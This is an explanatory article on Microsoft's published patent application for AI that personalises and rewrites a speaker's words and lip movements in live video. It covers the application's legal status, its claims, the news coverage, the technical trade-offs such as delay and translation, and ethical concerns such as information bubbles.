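# Microsoft's patent application for rewriting speech and lip movements in live video

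## What Microsoft filed and what a patent application can show

In patent application US 2026/0341309 A1, Microsoft seeks exclusive rights over software that changes a speaker's words in live video. An AI agent would listen to the audio and use a stored profile of the viewer to help decide which words to change. A generative AI system would then produce audio of the replacement words and redraw the speaker's mouth to match, with a delay of a few seconds. Two people with different profiles could therefore hear different versions of the same speech.

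The US patent office published the application on 29 October 2026 and has not granted a patent on it. Justia's *Near Real-Time Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enhancement of Video or Augmented Reality (AR)* (2026), a page on a free legal database, reproduces Microsoft's text. Patentlyze's *Microsoft Files Patent to Rewrite What Speakers Say in Live Video* (2026), the first news report on the filing, lists the inventors and the examiner. Mark's *Microsoft files patent for AI that can rewrite what people say* (2026) also gives the application number.

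| Item | Record |
| --- | --- |
| Publication number | US 2026/0341309 A1 |
| Application number | 19/193,093 |
| Title (without its bracketed abbreviations) | Near Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Enhancement of Video or Augmented Reality Presentations of Live Events |
| Applicant | Microsoft Technology Licensing, LLC |
| Inventors | David Callaghan, Dinesh Kumar |
| Filing date | 29 April 2025 |
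| Publication date | 29 October 2026 |
| Contents | 20 claims, 11 drawings |
| Examiner | Gelek W. Topgyal (Art Unit 2481) |

Microsoft begins the application with a modest problem, which is that people who give talks use filler words such as "um", pet phrases and colloquial terms. Ordinary recording follows what Microsoft calls an "exact copy" model, so it captures them all, and removing them takes special tools and skilled technicians. Microsoft adds that its examples are not limited to solving this problem. Patent applications commonly include such a statement to keep other uses open.

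The summary covers software that edits a finished recording for an intended audience and a version that edits a live event for a particular user within seconds. The title and the claims that Patentlyze describes concern the live version.

### An application is not a patent

A patent application is a request for a patent, so this one does not let Microsoft sue others over live speech editing. A granted patent would only let Microsoft sue others who make, use or sell what it covers. It would not require the company to build anything, or protect a product from claims under other people's patents or other laws.

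The code at the end of a patent document's number shows whether it is an application or a granted patent. "A1" marks a published application, and "B2" marks a granted patent whose application the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) had published earlier. USPTO's *US 12,394,447 B2* (2025), for example, is a granted patent on an unrelated invention, which gives two participants in one conference call differently arranged screens. Justia's label for Microsoft's application, "issued October 29, 2026", is confusing because patent lawyers use "issued" only for granted patents.

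US law requires the patent office to publish most applications about 18 months after the earliest filing date the applicant can rely on. Congress adopted the rule in 1999, bringing the country closer to practice in Europe and Japan. An inventor has twelve months after a first filing to seek protection abroad while keeping the original date, and the remaining six give the office time to prepare the document. Publication lets other companies see what is pending before examination, which can take years, is finished. An applicant who forgoes protection abroad can ask the office not to publish. Microsoft filed on 29 April 2025, and 18 months after that is 29 October 2026. The application became public when it did because of this schedule, so the timing does not indicate that a launch is coming.

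Each claim in a patent application is a numbered sentence that defines what the applicant wants exclusive rights over. The description explains the invention and lists possible uses. Courts consult the description to interpret the words of a claim, but it does not set the legal scope. Microsoft likewise says that its application's summary is not "an aid in determining the scope of the claimed subject matter".

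Claim 1 appears to be narrower than the summary in Microsoft's application. In the passage that Patentlyze quotes from the claim, the AI agent picks words by a set of parameters "and based on a profile of a user". On a plain reading, software has to use both the parameters and a viewer profile to fall within the claim, so a tool that stripped every "um" for everybody, without a profile, would fall outside it. Microsoft wrote "and/or" in the summary, so either one would be enough there.

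An independent claim stands alone, while a dependent claim includes everything in an earlier claim and adds a condition. Patentlyze identifies claim 1 and a second independent claim on translation, in which the system replaces words in a language missing from the viewer's profile. One dependent claim adds that the system keeps the original recording. If an examiner finds a broad claim too close to earlier work, the applicant can fall back on a narrower dependent claim.

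Much of the news coverage leaves out this distinction. Mark, for instance, lists searching the internet for replacement words, removing long pauses, and using camera angles that draw attention away from the speaker, without indicating which of these Microsoft claims and which it only mentions. TechSpot's *Microsoft patent filing describes AI that rewrites what people say in livestreams* is more careful, and treats word replacement and translation as separate claims.

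### The examiner's first review

An examiner searches earlier patents and publications and compares each claim with them. If a single earlier document contains everything in a claim, the claim fails for lack of novelty. It also fails if earlier work would have made the claimed combination obvious to a skilled person. The applicant can then contest the rejection or amend the claims, usually by adding conditions, and the examiner reviews the application again.

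Topgyal's first review of Microsoft's application is dated 29 July 2026, fifteen months after filing and three months before publication. Patentlyze reports that the examiner rejected the claims as filed, which it calls routine and usually followed by amendments. Mark gives the same account.

DoNews' *微软申请AI实时语音唇动同步修改专利* (2026), a brief item in Chinese, reports instead that the examiner rejected only some of the claims. It carries a notice that an AI model generated the text, so Patentlyze deserves more trust here. But Patentlyze is not entirely consistent, because its status line reads "Examiner raised objections", and in US practice an objection differs from a rejection. Examiners often reject the broad claims and only object to a dependent claim that they would allow if the applicant rewrote it to stand alone. Such a mixed result could explain both versions, though neither outlet reports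 one. Only the office action, the examiner's written decision, would show which claims were rejected. None of the three accounts gives the examiner's grounds or names the earlier patents behind them, so they don't show how close Microsoft's idea is to existing work.

Two other cases help to show what "routine" means. Prosecution Insights' *Enhancement of Disrupted Video Streams*, a page from a service that tracks patent examination, concerns another Microsoft video application. Its examiner had granted 81% of resolved cases (354 of 438) but still issued a final rejection for obviousness in the second round. (After a "final" rejection, the applicant can still appeal or pay for further examination.) Prosecution Insights' *Content System with Speech-Related Audio Content Replacement Feature* covers an application closer in subject, by the streaming company Roku, on replacing speech in media.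 Roku filed it in June 2023, and by April 2026 it had reached a third round, with the examiner raising objections on both novelty and obviousness. Neither examiner is Topgyal, and two cases are too few to estimate the odds for Microsoft's application. They do show that an application can continue after a rejection, though continuing does not guarantee a grant.

The Roku application predates Microsoft's by almost two years, so an examiner might cite it against claim 1. It is unknown whether Topgyal did so.

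An applicant normally has three months to answer a first rejection and can pay to extend that to six. Counted from 29 July, the ordinary deadline fell on 29 October 2026, the day of publication, and the extended deadline falls on 29 January 2027. On 22 November, Mark wrote that Microsoft could still respond and mentioned no amendment or later decision. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because Mark writes for a market-news blog and links to Justia and two technology sites, not to the patent office's own file. If Microsoft amends its claims, any eventual patent could cover less than the claims published in October.

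### How the filing became news

Patentlyze, a website that monitors large technology companies' patent filings, wrote about the application on 30 October, the day after it was published. Two days later, Harrison Dupré (2026) covered it for the technology site Futurism in *Microsoft Patents an AI That Can Literally Put Words in People's Mouths*, crediting Patentlyze and linking to the patent office's copy of the document. Harrison Dupré also predicted that abuse would follow almost immediately. This judgement about how people would use such a tool may be sound, but it does not come from Microsoft's text.

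The Futurism headline is wrong on the law because Microsoft has only applied for a patent on the system. The examiner had rejected claims in the application three months before the headline ran. Later coverage repeated the error in milder forms. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's AI Patent Could Put Words in Your Mouth Mid-Sentence* (2026) has "patent" in the headline but "patent application" in its summary for search engines. On 7 November the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24 retold Futurism's article in *Microsoft patent proposes AI tool to rewrite speech in live broadcasts* (bdnews24.com News Service, 2026), writing that Microsoft "has filed a patent". People who work with patents use that phrase loosely for an application, but a general reader will probably take it to mean that Microsoft owns a patent.

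Microsoft has said very little about the application. Harrison Dupré reported that the company did not immediately respond to Futurism. TechSpot wrote on 7 November that "Microsoft says" the patent is only for cleaning up and translating broadcasts, but it names no spokesperson and quotes no statement, so it appears to be paraphrasing the application. Neither bdnews24 nor Mark quotes the company, and Mark notes that Microsoft has announced no plans to release the technology.

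### What a filing is evidence of

The application shows that Callaghan and Kumar had written down this design by April 2025 and that Microsoft thought it was worth the fees and legal work of filing. This is evidence of interest, but it is limited because filing costs much less than building a product. Companies also file for reasons that don't require a product, such as keeping a rival out of an area or having something to bargain with in a later dispute.

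TechSpot acknowledges that patents do not always become products, but argues that frequent filings of this kind by Microsoft, Sony and others show strong interest in real-time AI editing. Its examples include a Microsoft application from July 2026 on rewriting a game's code to suit the player's behaviour. Patentlyze counts the speech-editing application as the sixth Microsoft filing on its watchlist for AI photo editing. Several filings on a theme are stronger evidence of interest than one, but both outlets pick striking cases from the very large number of applications these companies file, and it is hard to say whether six is many without knowing that total.

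Even several filings would not show that the system works. US patent applicants do not normally have to provide a working model. They must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and the examiner judges that description without running any software. The AI incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, includes a similar case. OECD's *Sony Patents AI System for Real-Time Media Censorship* (2025) concerns a Sony application for software that would filter or replace sensitive material in games and other media as people watch. The entry is an AI-generated summary and does not represent the OECD's official view. It records concerns about artistic freedom and notes that no harm has yet occurred.

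The delay figure is part of a definition, but it is easy to mistake for a test result. Patentlyze explains that Microsoft defines "near-real-time" as within a few seconds, roughly 1 to 10. Mark's article turns this into a statement that the edited feed could reach viewers within 1 to 10 seconds, and DoNews gives about 1 to 10 seconds as the processing delay, as if it had been measured. The range sets what the term covers in a patent claim, so a system that took a minute would fall outside it.

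## How the filing would choose which words to change, and for whom

Claim 1 of Microsoft's application starts with choosing the words to change and then turns to making the new sound and pictures. The passage that Patentlyze quotes from the claim, read with the abstract on Justia, gives this order:

1. Software scans the live audio for spoken words.
2. The AI agent checks the words against "a first set of parameters" and a profile of the user, who is the person watching.
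3. The agent marks "one or more" words to modify.
4. The generative AI system exchanges each marked word for a replacement, which also depends on the user's profile.

The process therefore uses the profile twice, at steps 2 and 4. An agent might mark "y'all" for two viewers, and one could then hear "everyone" while the other hears "you lot".

It is less clear how the system would handle a word like "um", which would naturally be removed rather than replaced. Harrison Dupré writes that the system would "alter or remove" words, but Microsoft's abstract mentions only replacement words. The verb "modify" in the quoted part of claim 1 is broad enough to include deletion. But if the rest of the claim requires a replacement word, software that only deletes words might fall outside it.

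The delay limits how much speech the agent can process before it decides whether to change a word. At 150 words a minute, a common rate for spoken English, a 1-second delay would give the agent two or three words beyond the one it is evaluating, and a 10-second delay would give it about 25. The real numbers would be lower, because producing the new sound and video takes up part of the delay. The amount of context needed also varies widely from word to word.

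### What the agent would have to know

Harrison Dupré quotes many of the word categories in the filing, and Mark adds more examples. Microsoft puts several of them in one list, from "mumbled words" to "inappropriate words", although an agent would need quite different knowledge to recognise each. The table instead sorts the categories by the knowledge needed.

| What the agent must know | Categories | Would viewers agree on the edit? |
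| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | Background noise, audio feedback, long pauses, "um" and "uh", stutters | Mostly |
| Language | "You know" as a filler; mumbled, mispronounced and misused words; coined terms; idioms such as "bite the bullet" | Often, but accent and dialect divide them |
| Social norms | Offensive, insensitive and inappropriate words; "y'all" and "ain't", if someone thinks them improper | Often not |
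| Facts | Misspoken words, errors, out-of-date information | Only where the facts are settled |

Software can find noise, long pauses and most cases of "um" without understanding what the speaker says. Stutters are a little harder, since "no, no, no" may be a stutter or emphasis.

"You know" is a filler in "it was, you know, late" but not in "you know the answer", so the agent has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart. When a word is mumbled, the agent has to notice that it is unclear and guess what it was, and a wrong guess would put in a word the speaker never used. Identifying a mispronunciation requires a standard pronunciation, and an agent tuned to one accent would mark ordinary words spoken in another. Coined terms are the oddest entry on the list. Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in a 1976 book, and a lecture on the idea would have made little sense if software had replaced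 the new word with an old one.

A fixed list of swear words would catch many offensive terms, but the agent could not use it to distinguish insulting someone from repeating an insult, as a witness or a reporter sometimes has to. *Microsoft patent proposes AI tool to rewrite speech in live broadcasts* calls "y'all" a regional expression, and it is everyday grammar in the American South and for many Black Americans. Someone has to decide that it is a fault before software can mark it as one. Mark also lists concerts among the possible uses, and "gonna" may well be part of a song's lyrics.

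To catch misspoken words, the agent needs knowledge from outside the sentence. "The meeting is on Tuesday" is good English even if the speaker meant Thursday, and the agent can only catch the slip if it knows the timetable or what the speaker intended. Mark reports that the system could compare live speech with an existing script. That would work for someone reading a prepared talk, but it could also "correct" a speaker who left the script on purpose, for instance to respond to recent news.

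### What the profile contains and who controls it

Patentlyze and TechSpot give age, language and location as examples of what a viewer profile could hold. Mark's longer list adds ethnicity, cultural background, religion, education level, and samples of speech and video. Mark's account is second-hand, so anyone relying on the longer list should check it against the description in the filing. The quoted part of claim 1 refers only to "a profile of a user", without specifying what the profile contains.

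Mark does not explain how the agent would use each field. Age might control swearing, education might control technical vocabulary, and religion might decide whether "oh my God" stays in. The purpose of speech and video samples is less clear for someone who is only watching. They may be for users who also appear on screen, since Mark reports that Microsoft's separate system for finished recordings could use samples of a speaker's face and voice.

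A setting such as "hide swearing" records what a viewer wants. If the agent used a field such as religion instead, it would have to guess the viewer's wishes from the group they belong to, and members of one religion disagree about whether "oh my God" is offensive. EU law also puts data about religion and ethnic origin among the special categories of personal data, which companies may process only under extra conditions.

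The profile *of* a user in the claim could be one the user set up or one a company compiled from account details or viewing history. Patentlyze describes it as "a profile you set up", which may well be what Microsoft intends. The quoted passage also doesn't specify who would write the parameters. The rules could come from the viewer, the broadcaster or the maker of the software, though Patentlyze sums up the step as "custom viewer rules".

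The speaker has no role in the quoted step, and the news reports don't mention any way for a speaker to approve or refuse an edit. Speakers might not even know their words were being changed. According to Patentlyze, the software could run on the viewer's own phone or augmented-reality glasses, so someone in a lecture hall could in principle filter the lecturer's words.

A research project with a similar aim gives the speaker more control. *SPARC* (2025), a short paper, describes a way to correct speech errors in near real time, since fixing mistakes after recording often doesn't help a live broadcast. The speaker runs the software while talking, and it puts the corrected audio back into the conversation. A person who stutters might welcome a tool like this and still object to strangers removing the stutter at their end. Harrison Dupré reports that Microsoft's filing includes removing stutters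 and speech impediments. The viewer's profile and the parameters would determine whether that happens.

### Replacement words from a search, and instant fact-checking

Many replacements are obvious from the sentence, such as "going to" for "gonna", but others need outside information. Harrison Dupré quotes "internet search" from the filing as one source of replacement words. Mark describes a wider role for search, in which the system would look for material on the topic being discussed on the internet or in databases, correct errors, and bring information up to date.

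It is unclear how firmly Microsoft is proposing instant fact-checking. Patentlyze writes that the filing "floats instant fact-checking", which sounds more like a suggestion than a worked-out part of the design. TechSpot says only that claim 1 "could also support" fact-checking. The quoted part of the claim does not mention a search or facts.

The benefit is clearest in teaching. Suppose a pharmacology lecturer says "50 milligrams" but means 15. Some students will write down the dangerous number, and those who leave early will miss any later correction. Software that caught the slip within seconds would help the students, and the lecturer would probably be grateful. It could also catch an outdated population figure that a speaker quotes from an old census.

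Cutting an "um" doesn't change what a speaker asserts, but correcting a figure makes the speaker appear to assert something else. People watch a speech to learn about its subject and also about the person giving it, and a correction can help with the subject while misleading them about the person. If a candidate gets the unemployment rate badly wrong and viewers hear the right figure, they learn the rate but don't find out that the candidate didn't know it, which may be more useful to a voter.

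If the agent corrected a speaker's figure in a debate, an opponent who replied "that figure is wrong" would seem to be disputing a correct one, unless the agent rewrote the reply too. Similarly, if a speaker used an offensive word and then apologised for it, a viewer whose profile had removed the word would hear the apology but not the word that prompted it.

Cutting fillers can also change what viewers learn about a speaker, because hesitation carries information. If a reporter asks a minister "Did you know?", a long pause and an "um" may be the most telling part of the interview. But this is true of only a small share of fillers, whereas a factual correction always changes the content of what someone said.

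The correction may also be wrong. When a scientist announces a new result at a conference, no web page contains it yet, and a search would favour the older figure. A speaker might also quote an error in order to refute it, saying "the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", pausing for effect, and then explaining why it isn't. An agent that acted during the pause would correct the false sentence, and the speaker would then refute a claim the audience never heard. A note on the screen could provide the same fact-check without changing the speaker's words.

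### One sentence, two viewers

Suppose a tour guide in San Francisco says on a livestream, "Um, y'all, the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1936, and it was a damn hard job." One viewer is an adult in Texas who has asked only to have fillers removed. The other is a twelve-year-old in London whose profile is also set to replace colloquial terms and swearing and to correct facts.

| The guide's words | Adult in Texas | Child in London |
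| --- | --- | --- |
| "Um" | removed | removed |
| "y'all" | "y'all" | "everyone" |
| "1936" | "1936" | "1937" |
| "damn" | "damn" | "very" |

The adult hears, "Y'all, the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1936, and it was a damn hard job." The child hears, "Everyone, the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, and it was a very hard job." The guide's mouth would match the words in both versions.

The child gets the right year, since the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. But San Francisco's Bay Bridge opened in 1936, and if the guide was thinking of that one, the year was correct and the name was wrong. The agent would then have produced a true sentence about the wrong bridge. The guide's next remark, perhaps about driving across to Oakland, would show which bridge the guide meant, but it might come too late for the agent to use.

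IBTimes UK infers from the filing that viewers could get "potentially different versions of the same speech". The inference is safe because the live system edits the video for one user at a time.

Each on/off setting doubles the number of possible versions of a video, so five settings (say for fillers, stutters, colloquial terms, offensive words and facts) give 32. According to Patentlyze, the same setup could also translate speech, and a choice of ten languages would bring the total to 320. If the software also applied different rules to four age bands, the total would reach 1,280.

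These totals count combinations of settings, and many combinations would sound the same for any one sentence. The guide did not stutter, for example, so the stutter setting changes nothing and there are only 16 different versions in English. But a generative system might choose "everyone" one time and "all of you" another, so two viewers with identical profiles might hear different words. Today a journalist can usually find out what a politician's audience heard by watching one broadcast, but with this system the journalist would receive only one of many versions.

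### Information bubbles, comfort and access

Harrison Dupré worries about filters that "subtly alter reality as it takes place", differently for each person. On this account, viewers could follow any live event without hearing what they don't want to hear. *Microsoft patent proposes AI tool to rewrite speech in live broadcasts* relays this as a concern about personalised information bubbles, in which people mostly encounter material that suits them. 环球网's *直播不再真实？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Futurism article, uses a similar term, "information cocoons", and weighs the concern against the technology's value for accessibility and translation.

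Microsoft's design could change the words inside a speech, so two people who watched the same speech might no longer have the same words to argue about. The usual worry about filter bubbles is about which items reach a person, such as when a recommendation system shows one voter a candidate's speech and another a cooking video. People may also be less likely to notice changes within a speech, because a viewer has little reason to suspect that a sentence in a live speech has another version, whereas someone who follows only one newspaper knows that others exist.

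How serious this is depends on what the filter changes. Removing every "um" wouldn't distort a viewer's picture of the world, but removing offensive language could. Suppose a politician uses a slur for an ethnic group, and the agent uses the ethnicity in each viewer's profile to decide what that viewer would find insensitive. Members of that group would then be the least likely to learn what the politician had called them. The filing doesn't describe such a case, and it depends on Mark's longer list of profile fields being right, but it would follow quite naturally from combining that list with the category of insensitive words.

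None of these outlets offers evidence that such filtering would change anyone's beliefs. They argue about what the design would permit, and Microsoft's stated aim is much more ordinary. The benefits are also predicted, but some are concrete. El Khyat (2026), in *Microsoft's new AI patent could put words in your mouth. Literally*, describes an online lecture in English whose speaker appears to talk fluently in French or Arabic. That would greatly help a student who struggles to read subtitles while following a diagram. Replacing "bite the bullet" with plain wording would help people learning English, and clearer versions of mumbled words could help people who are hard of hearing.

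Sparing viewers discomfort also has some value. Parents already try to keep swearing away from small children, and television stations bleep it out for everyone. A viewer-level filter would let adults hear the original while children heard a milder version, which is arguably fairer to both than a single rule. With a bleep, though, the audience knows that something is missing, which a smooth replacement with matching lip movements would hide.

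The case for the design is therefore strongest when viewers choose an edit themselves and it preserves the speaker's meaning, as when it removes noise or most fillers, or translates faithfully. It is weakest when software infers from someone's religion or ethnicity what they should not hear, or changes a fact but still attributes the statement to the speaker. The part of claim 1 that Patentlyze quotes does not distinguish between these uses, so it would cover an agent that marks "um" and one that marks "1936", provided each works from a set of parameters and a profile.

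## How the filing would edit the voice and the face together

After the agent marks a word, the generative AI system has to change both the sound and the picture. Patentlyze describes the first of Microsoft's 11 drawings as showing cameras and microphones that capture people speaking, so that AI can replace their words and alter the video frames before display. A viewer who sees only the edited video therefore has no original to compare it with.

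### From a marked word to the screen

In the tour guide example, the child in London hears "everyone" where the guide said "y'all". Suppose "y'all" lasts 0.3 seconds and "everyone" lasts 0.5. (The timings here and in the later examples are illustrative and do not come from Microsoft.) The edit would go like this:

1. The system finds the exact start and end of "y'all".
2. It generates the sound of "everyone" and puts it in place of the old word.
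3. It generates video frames in which the guide's mouth forms "everyone".
4. It reworks the sound and video just before and just after the new word.

Patentlyze's account of the claims covers the new sound, the new frames and the reworked joins. It doesn't mention finding where the word starts and ends, which software must do to replace it.

The new sound has to match the guide's surroundings as well as the guide's voice. If the traffic noise behind the guide dropped out for half a second, listeners would notice the gap even if the new word sounded perfect. If the guide is shouting over the traffic, the new word has to sound shouted too.

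At 30 frames a second, "y'all" takes up 9 frames of video and "everyone" takes up 15. To say "everyone", a speaker also has to touch the lower lip to the upper teeth for the "v" and round the lips for the "w", neither of which happens in "y'all". El Khyat writes that the system would adjust the surrounding facial movements too, which makes sense because the jaw and cheeks move with the lips.

The six extra frames have no counterpart in the recording. The system could generate the whole picture for them, including the guide's head and hands and the background. Or it could spread the nine recorded frames over the longer time and redraw only the mouth, but then the guide would move at 60% of normal speed for half a second.

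The system has to produce the voice at least slightly ahead of the face, because the shape of the lips depends on the sound. tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, explains this problem for AI characters in video calls, where the software draws lips to match speech it is still generating. Those characters are supposed to start answering within about 0.3 seconds. Microsoft's design would have a few seconds, so it could finish the sound of a word before drawing its first frame.

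The transitions are necessary because the sounds of speech overlap. A speaker's lips start to round for a "w" during the previous sound, so changing one word leaves the mouth in the wrong shape at the end of the word before it. Harrison Dupré quotes Microsoft's aim as "smooth transitions".

Removing a word creates a different problem, because the speaker's head may turn during the deleted frames. At 30 frames per second, an "um" of 0.4 seconds fills 12 frames. If the system deleted them without other changes, the head could appear to jump, which film editors call a jump cut. To hide the jump, the system might redraw five frames on each side of the cut, 10 in all, so that the head moves smoothly from the old position to the new one.

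Editors often hide a jump cut by briefly showing something else, such as the audience or a slide. The changes of camera angle that Mark lists could do the same, though Mark doesn't connect them to hiding edits. The system wouldn't have to redraw a mouth that is off the screen, but it would need a second camera or some other picture to switch to.

### What Microsoft leaves open

The terms "AI agent" and "generative AI system" describe functions, and neither Patentlyze nor TechSpot names a model that would perform them. Patent applications normally don't name specific models, because models go out of date quickly and a competitor could easily avoid a claim that named one by using another.

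Microsoft has its own talking-face model, VASA-1. At its Ignite conference in 2025, it opened a public preview of Photo Avatar, which uses the model to turn a single photograph into a speaking character (Microsoft, 2025). So the company had relevant technology within months of filing, but animating a photograph is a different task from changing half a second of real footage and then returning to the real footage.

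Fora Soft, a video software company, distinguishes lip-sync editing, which changes only the mouth in existing footage, from avatar generation, which creates the entire speaking person. Microsoft's live system seems closer to lip-sync editing, since Patentlyze describes it as redrawing the speaker's mouth. That would keep most of the picture real, but the system would still have the problem of the six missing frames.

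Hand gestures are even harder to match to the edited speech. People time their gestures to their words, often bringing a hand down on the syllable they stress. If the new word is longer or has its stress elsewhere, the gesture will be slightly off, though few viewers would notice this in a single word. A factual correction could cause a more visible mismatch, for example if a speaker holds up two fingers while saying "two" and the agent changes the word to "three". The published accounts of the filing mention edits to the mouth and face but not to the hands.

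It is also unclear where the new voice would come from. Removing an "um" needs no new voice, but "everyone" has to sound like the guide. Atlassian's *Speech Editing at Loom* describes a video-messaging product that copies the user's voice, so the user can record a message once and swap in each customer's name. Voice samples are easy to get there because the speaker is a user of the product. In Microsoft's design the user is the viewer and the speaker may be a stranger, so samples may be harder to get.

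The system could copy the speaker's voice from earlier recordings, which would work for a president but not for an audience member asking a question. It could also learn the voice from the broadcast, but might then have to leave a new speaker's first sentences unedited. According to Patentlyze's summary, the claims require new words in the audio, but the summary doesn't specify whether they must be in the speaker's own voice. A system that used a stock voice might fall within the claims, but it couldn't hide a one-word edit.

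### How edits use up the delay

The delay has to be long enough for the agent to listen and to generate new sound and frames. Broadcasters already delay some live programmes by a few seconds to catch swearing, so Microsoft's range of about 1 to 10 seconds would not seem strange to viewers.

A longer delay also improves the transcript the agent works from. *Introducing Post-Stream Refinement* (SolarRezaei, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes a trade-off between speed and accuracy in live speech recognition. The most accurate methods have needed whole segments of audio, so they are too slow for applications that need text instantly. Accuracy matters more for editing than for captions, because viewers can still hear the right word when a live caption is wrong, but not when the agent transcribes a word incorrectly and replaces it.

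A bleep lasts as long as the word it covers, so it leaves the delay unchanged. Microsoft's edits could make the speech shorter or longer, and then the delay changes with every edit:

running delay = starting delay + the sum of (new length − old length) over all edits so far

Suppose the video starts 5 seconds behind the event and the system needs 2 seconds to process each moment. The delay can't fall below 2 seconds, or the system would have nothing finished to show. That leaves 3 seconds to spare. Cutting a 0.4-second "um" moves the viewer 0.4 seconds closer to the live event. Twelve such cuts a minute shorten the delay by 4.8 seconds a minute, which uses up the spare 3 seconds in 37.5 seconds (3 ÷ 4.8 × 60).

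If the speaker says "um" every 5 seconds, the first seven cuts reduce the delay to 2.2 seconds. Cutting the eighth "um", 40 seconds into the talk, would reduce it to 1.8 seconds, which is too short.

A longer delay only postpones this. With a 10-second delay, the system has 8 spare seconds, which it uses up in 100 seconds. An hour-long lecture with 12 "ums" a minute contains 288 seconds of "um", so a system that cut them all would have to start almost five minutes behind. Otherwise, the shortened version would have to end before the lecture itself did.

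Longer replacements increase the delay. "Bite the bullet" might take 0.7 seconds to say and "accept something unpleasant" 1.3, which would add 0.6 seconds. Eight replacements like this in a minute would add 4.8 seconds. Starting from 5 seconds, the delay would pass 10 seconds after 62.5 seconds of speech, and the video would no longer be near-real-time in Microsoft's sense. After an hour, the viewer would be almost five minutes behind.

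| Edits in each minute | Change in delay per minute | Result, starting from 5 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 "ums" cut | −4.8 seconds | No spare delay after 37.5 seconds |
| 12 "ums" replaced by equally long silences | 0 | Delay stays at 5 seconds |
| 8 phrases replaced, each 0.6 seconds longer | +4.8 seconds | Delay passes 10 seconds after 62.5 seconds |
| 12 "ums" cut and 8 longer phrases added | 0 | Delay varies but returns to about 5 seconds |

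The easiest solution is to replace each "um" with 0.4 seconds of silence and a closed mouth, which keeps the delay constant and makes the speaker seem to pause for thought. The system would also keep the 12 frames, so the speaker's head wouldn't jump. Another option is to cut each "um" and play everything else at 92% of normal speed, which would stretch the remaining 55.2 seconds of speech to fill each minute. Many listeners would accept that in a lecture, but it would spoil a concert.

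Microsoft also wants to remove long pauses, which would use the same spare seconds, and cutting a single 3-second pause would use them all. Pauses are also the best time to rebuild the delay, because viewers won't notice if one lasts slightly longer. The system therefore couldn't keep removing both pauses and "ums" from a live speech for long, though it could remove them throughout a finished recording. Patentlyze's account of the claims doesn't cover how the system would keep the delay steady.

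Viewers with different profiles would also get out of sync. After 30 seconds, someone whose system had cut six "ums" would be 2.4 seconds ahead of someone whose system had changed nothing. This would hardly matter to people watching alone, but in a live chat, the viewer who was behind could read reactions to a joke before hearing it, and two people in the same room would laugh at different times.

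### Translating a whole speech

Under Microsoft's second independent claim, which covers translation, the system also redraws the video, including the speaker's lips, to match the translated words. The agent's choice is simpler here because it only has to compare the language being spoken with those in the viewer's profile. But the system has to edit much more, since nearly every word changes and the mouth must be redrawn in almost every frame that shows the speaker talking.

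Word order is the main difficulty in translation. When the system swaps "y'all" for "everyone", the rest of the sentence stays where it is. But languages order sentences differently, so a translator may need the end of a sentence before starting. In the German sentence "Ich habe den Mann, der gestern hier war, nicht gesehen" ("I didn't see the man who was here yesterday"), the words for "not" and "seen" come last, while the English translation has "didn't see" right after "I".

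At 150 words a minute, the ten German words take 4 seconds to say. A system that waits for the last word and then needs 2 seconds for processing would start the English sentence about 6 seconds behind, which is within Microsoft's range. But German sentences can be much longer, and one of 30 words takes 12 seconds, which is outside the range before any processing starts.

The system could avoid some of the waiting by guessing. If it guesses "I saw the man" and the speaker then says "nicht", the viewer has already heard the opposite of what the speaker meant. Spoken words can't be corrected afterwards the way words in live captions can. A safer method, which human interpreters often use, is to keep the original order and build a different sentence around it, such as "The man who was here yesterday, I didn't see him." The English is clumsier, but the translation can start sooner.

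The delay formula also applies to translation. If the translation takes 10% longer to say than the original, the delay grows by 6 seconds for every minute of continuous speech, so a 5-second delay would reach 10 seconds in 50 seconds. To keep the delay from growing, the system would have to speak faster, translate more concisely or use up the speaker's pauses. If the translation is shorter than the original, the system can wait.

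Gestures are a bigger problem for translation than for one-word edits. A lecturer who points at a diagram and says "this valve" may be pointing at the next part by the time "this valve" comes up in the translation. The system could shift the video to match, but the translated words may come in a different order from the gestures, in which case no single shift would align them all.

As Patentlyze describes the claim, the system replaces words in a language missing from the profile, which could include a single word in an otherwise English talk. If a teacher says, "The French for dog is *chien*", a student whose profile lists only English would hear, "The French for dog is dog." The product should leave the word alone, as a good interpreter would, but to do that it would have to infer why the teacher used French.

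Despite these difficulties, translation is arguably the most useful feature in the application. It is less likely to mislead than a one-word edit, because a viewer who knows the speaker is German knows that the English must come from software. The lip movements add less than the translation and account for much of the extra work.

### Where the software would run

According to Patentlyze, the system could run on the chips in phones, tablets, video cameras and augmented reality (AR) glasses, which add computer images to the wearer's view. Mark reports that it could also run in the cloud, on a company's servers.

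If a phone or tablet does the editing, the original stream reaches the viewer's device and the profile can stay there. That is better for privacy than sending someone's age, location and perhaps religion to a server. The drawback is that these devices have limited computing power. *StreamWise* (2026), a Microsoft Research paper, deals with generating several kinds of media in real time at scale, which is work for data centres. A single data-centre graphics processor can draw several hundred watts, while a phone runs on a few. Redrawing a mouth for half a second takes much less computation than generating whole scenes, so a phone might handle an occasional word substitution, such as "y'all", but struggle with continuous translation.

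A server has the computing power to edit the video but may have a million viewers. It wouldn't necessarily have to make a separate edit for each one, because viewers with the same settings could share a version. Sharing saves the most work for translation, where everyone who needs French can watch the same version, and less if every viewer's profile produces different replacement words.

Editing inside the camera works poorly with personal profiles because a camera usually sends one stream to everybody. It would need the profiles of everyone watching or have to send several versions. Editing in the camera would suit a private video call, or a broadcaster who wants the same clean-up for the whole audience, though a clean-up without viewer profiles might fall outside claim 1.

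AR glasses work like any other screen when the wearer is watching a distant event, but they have a problem when the wearer is in the lecture hall with the speaker. The wearer would hear "y'all" directly and then "everyone" a few seconds later. To prevent this, the device would have to block the sound of the room and cover the speaker's real face with delayed video, which would put the wearer a few seconds behind everyone else in the hall. This clearly isn't worthwhile for removing "um", but it could be for someone who doesn't understand the language, since conference interpreters already speak into listeners' headphones a few seconds behind the speaker.

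### Summary videos with new footage

Mark reports that the application also describes a separate system for finished recordings. This system would identify the main points of a speech or presentation and write a shorter script. It would then generate new sound and video of the original speaker delivering that script, possibly from samples of the person's face and voice.

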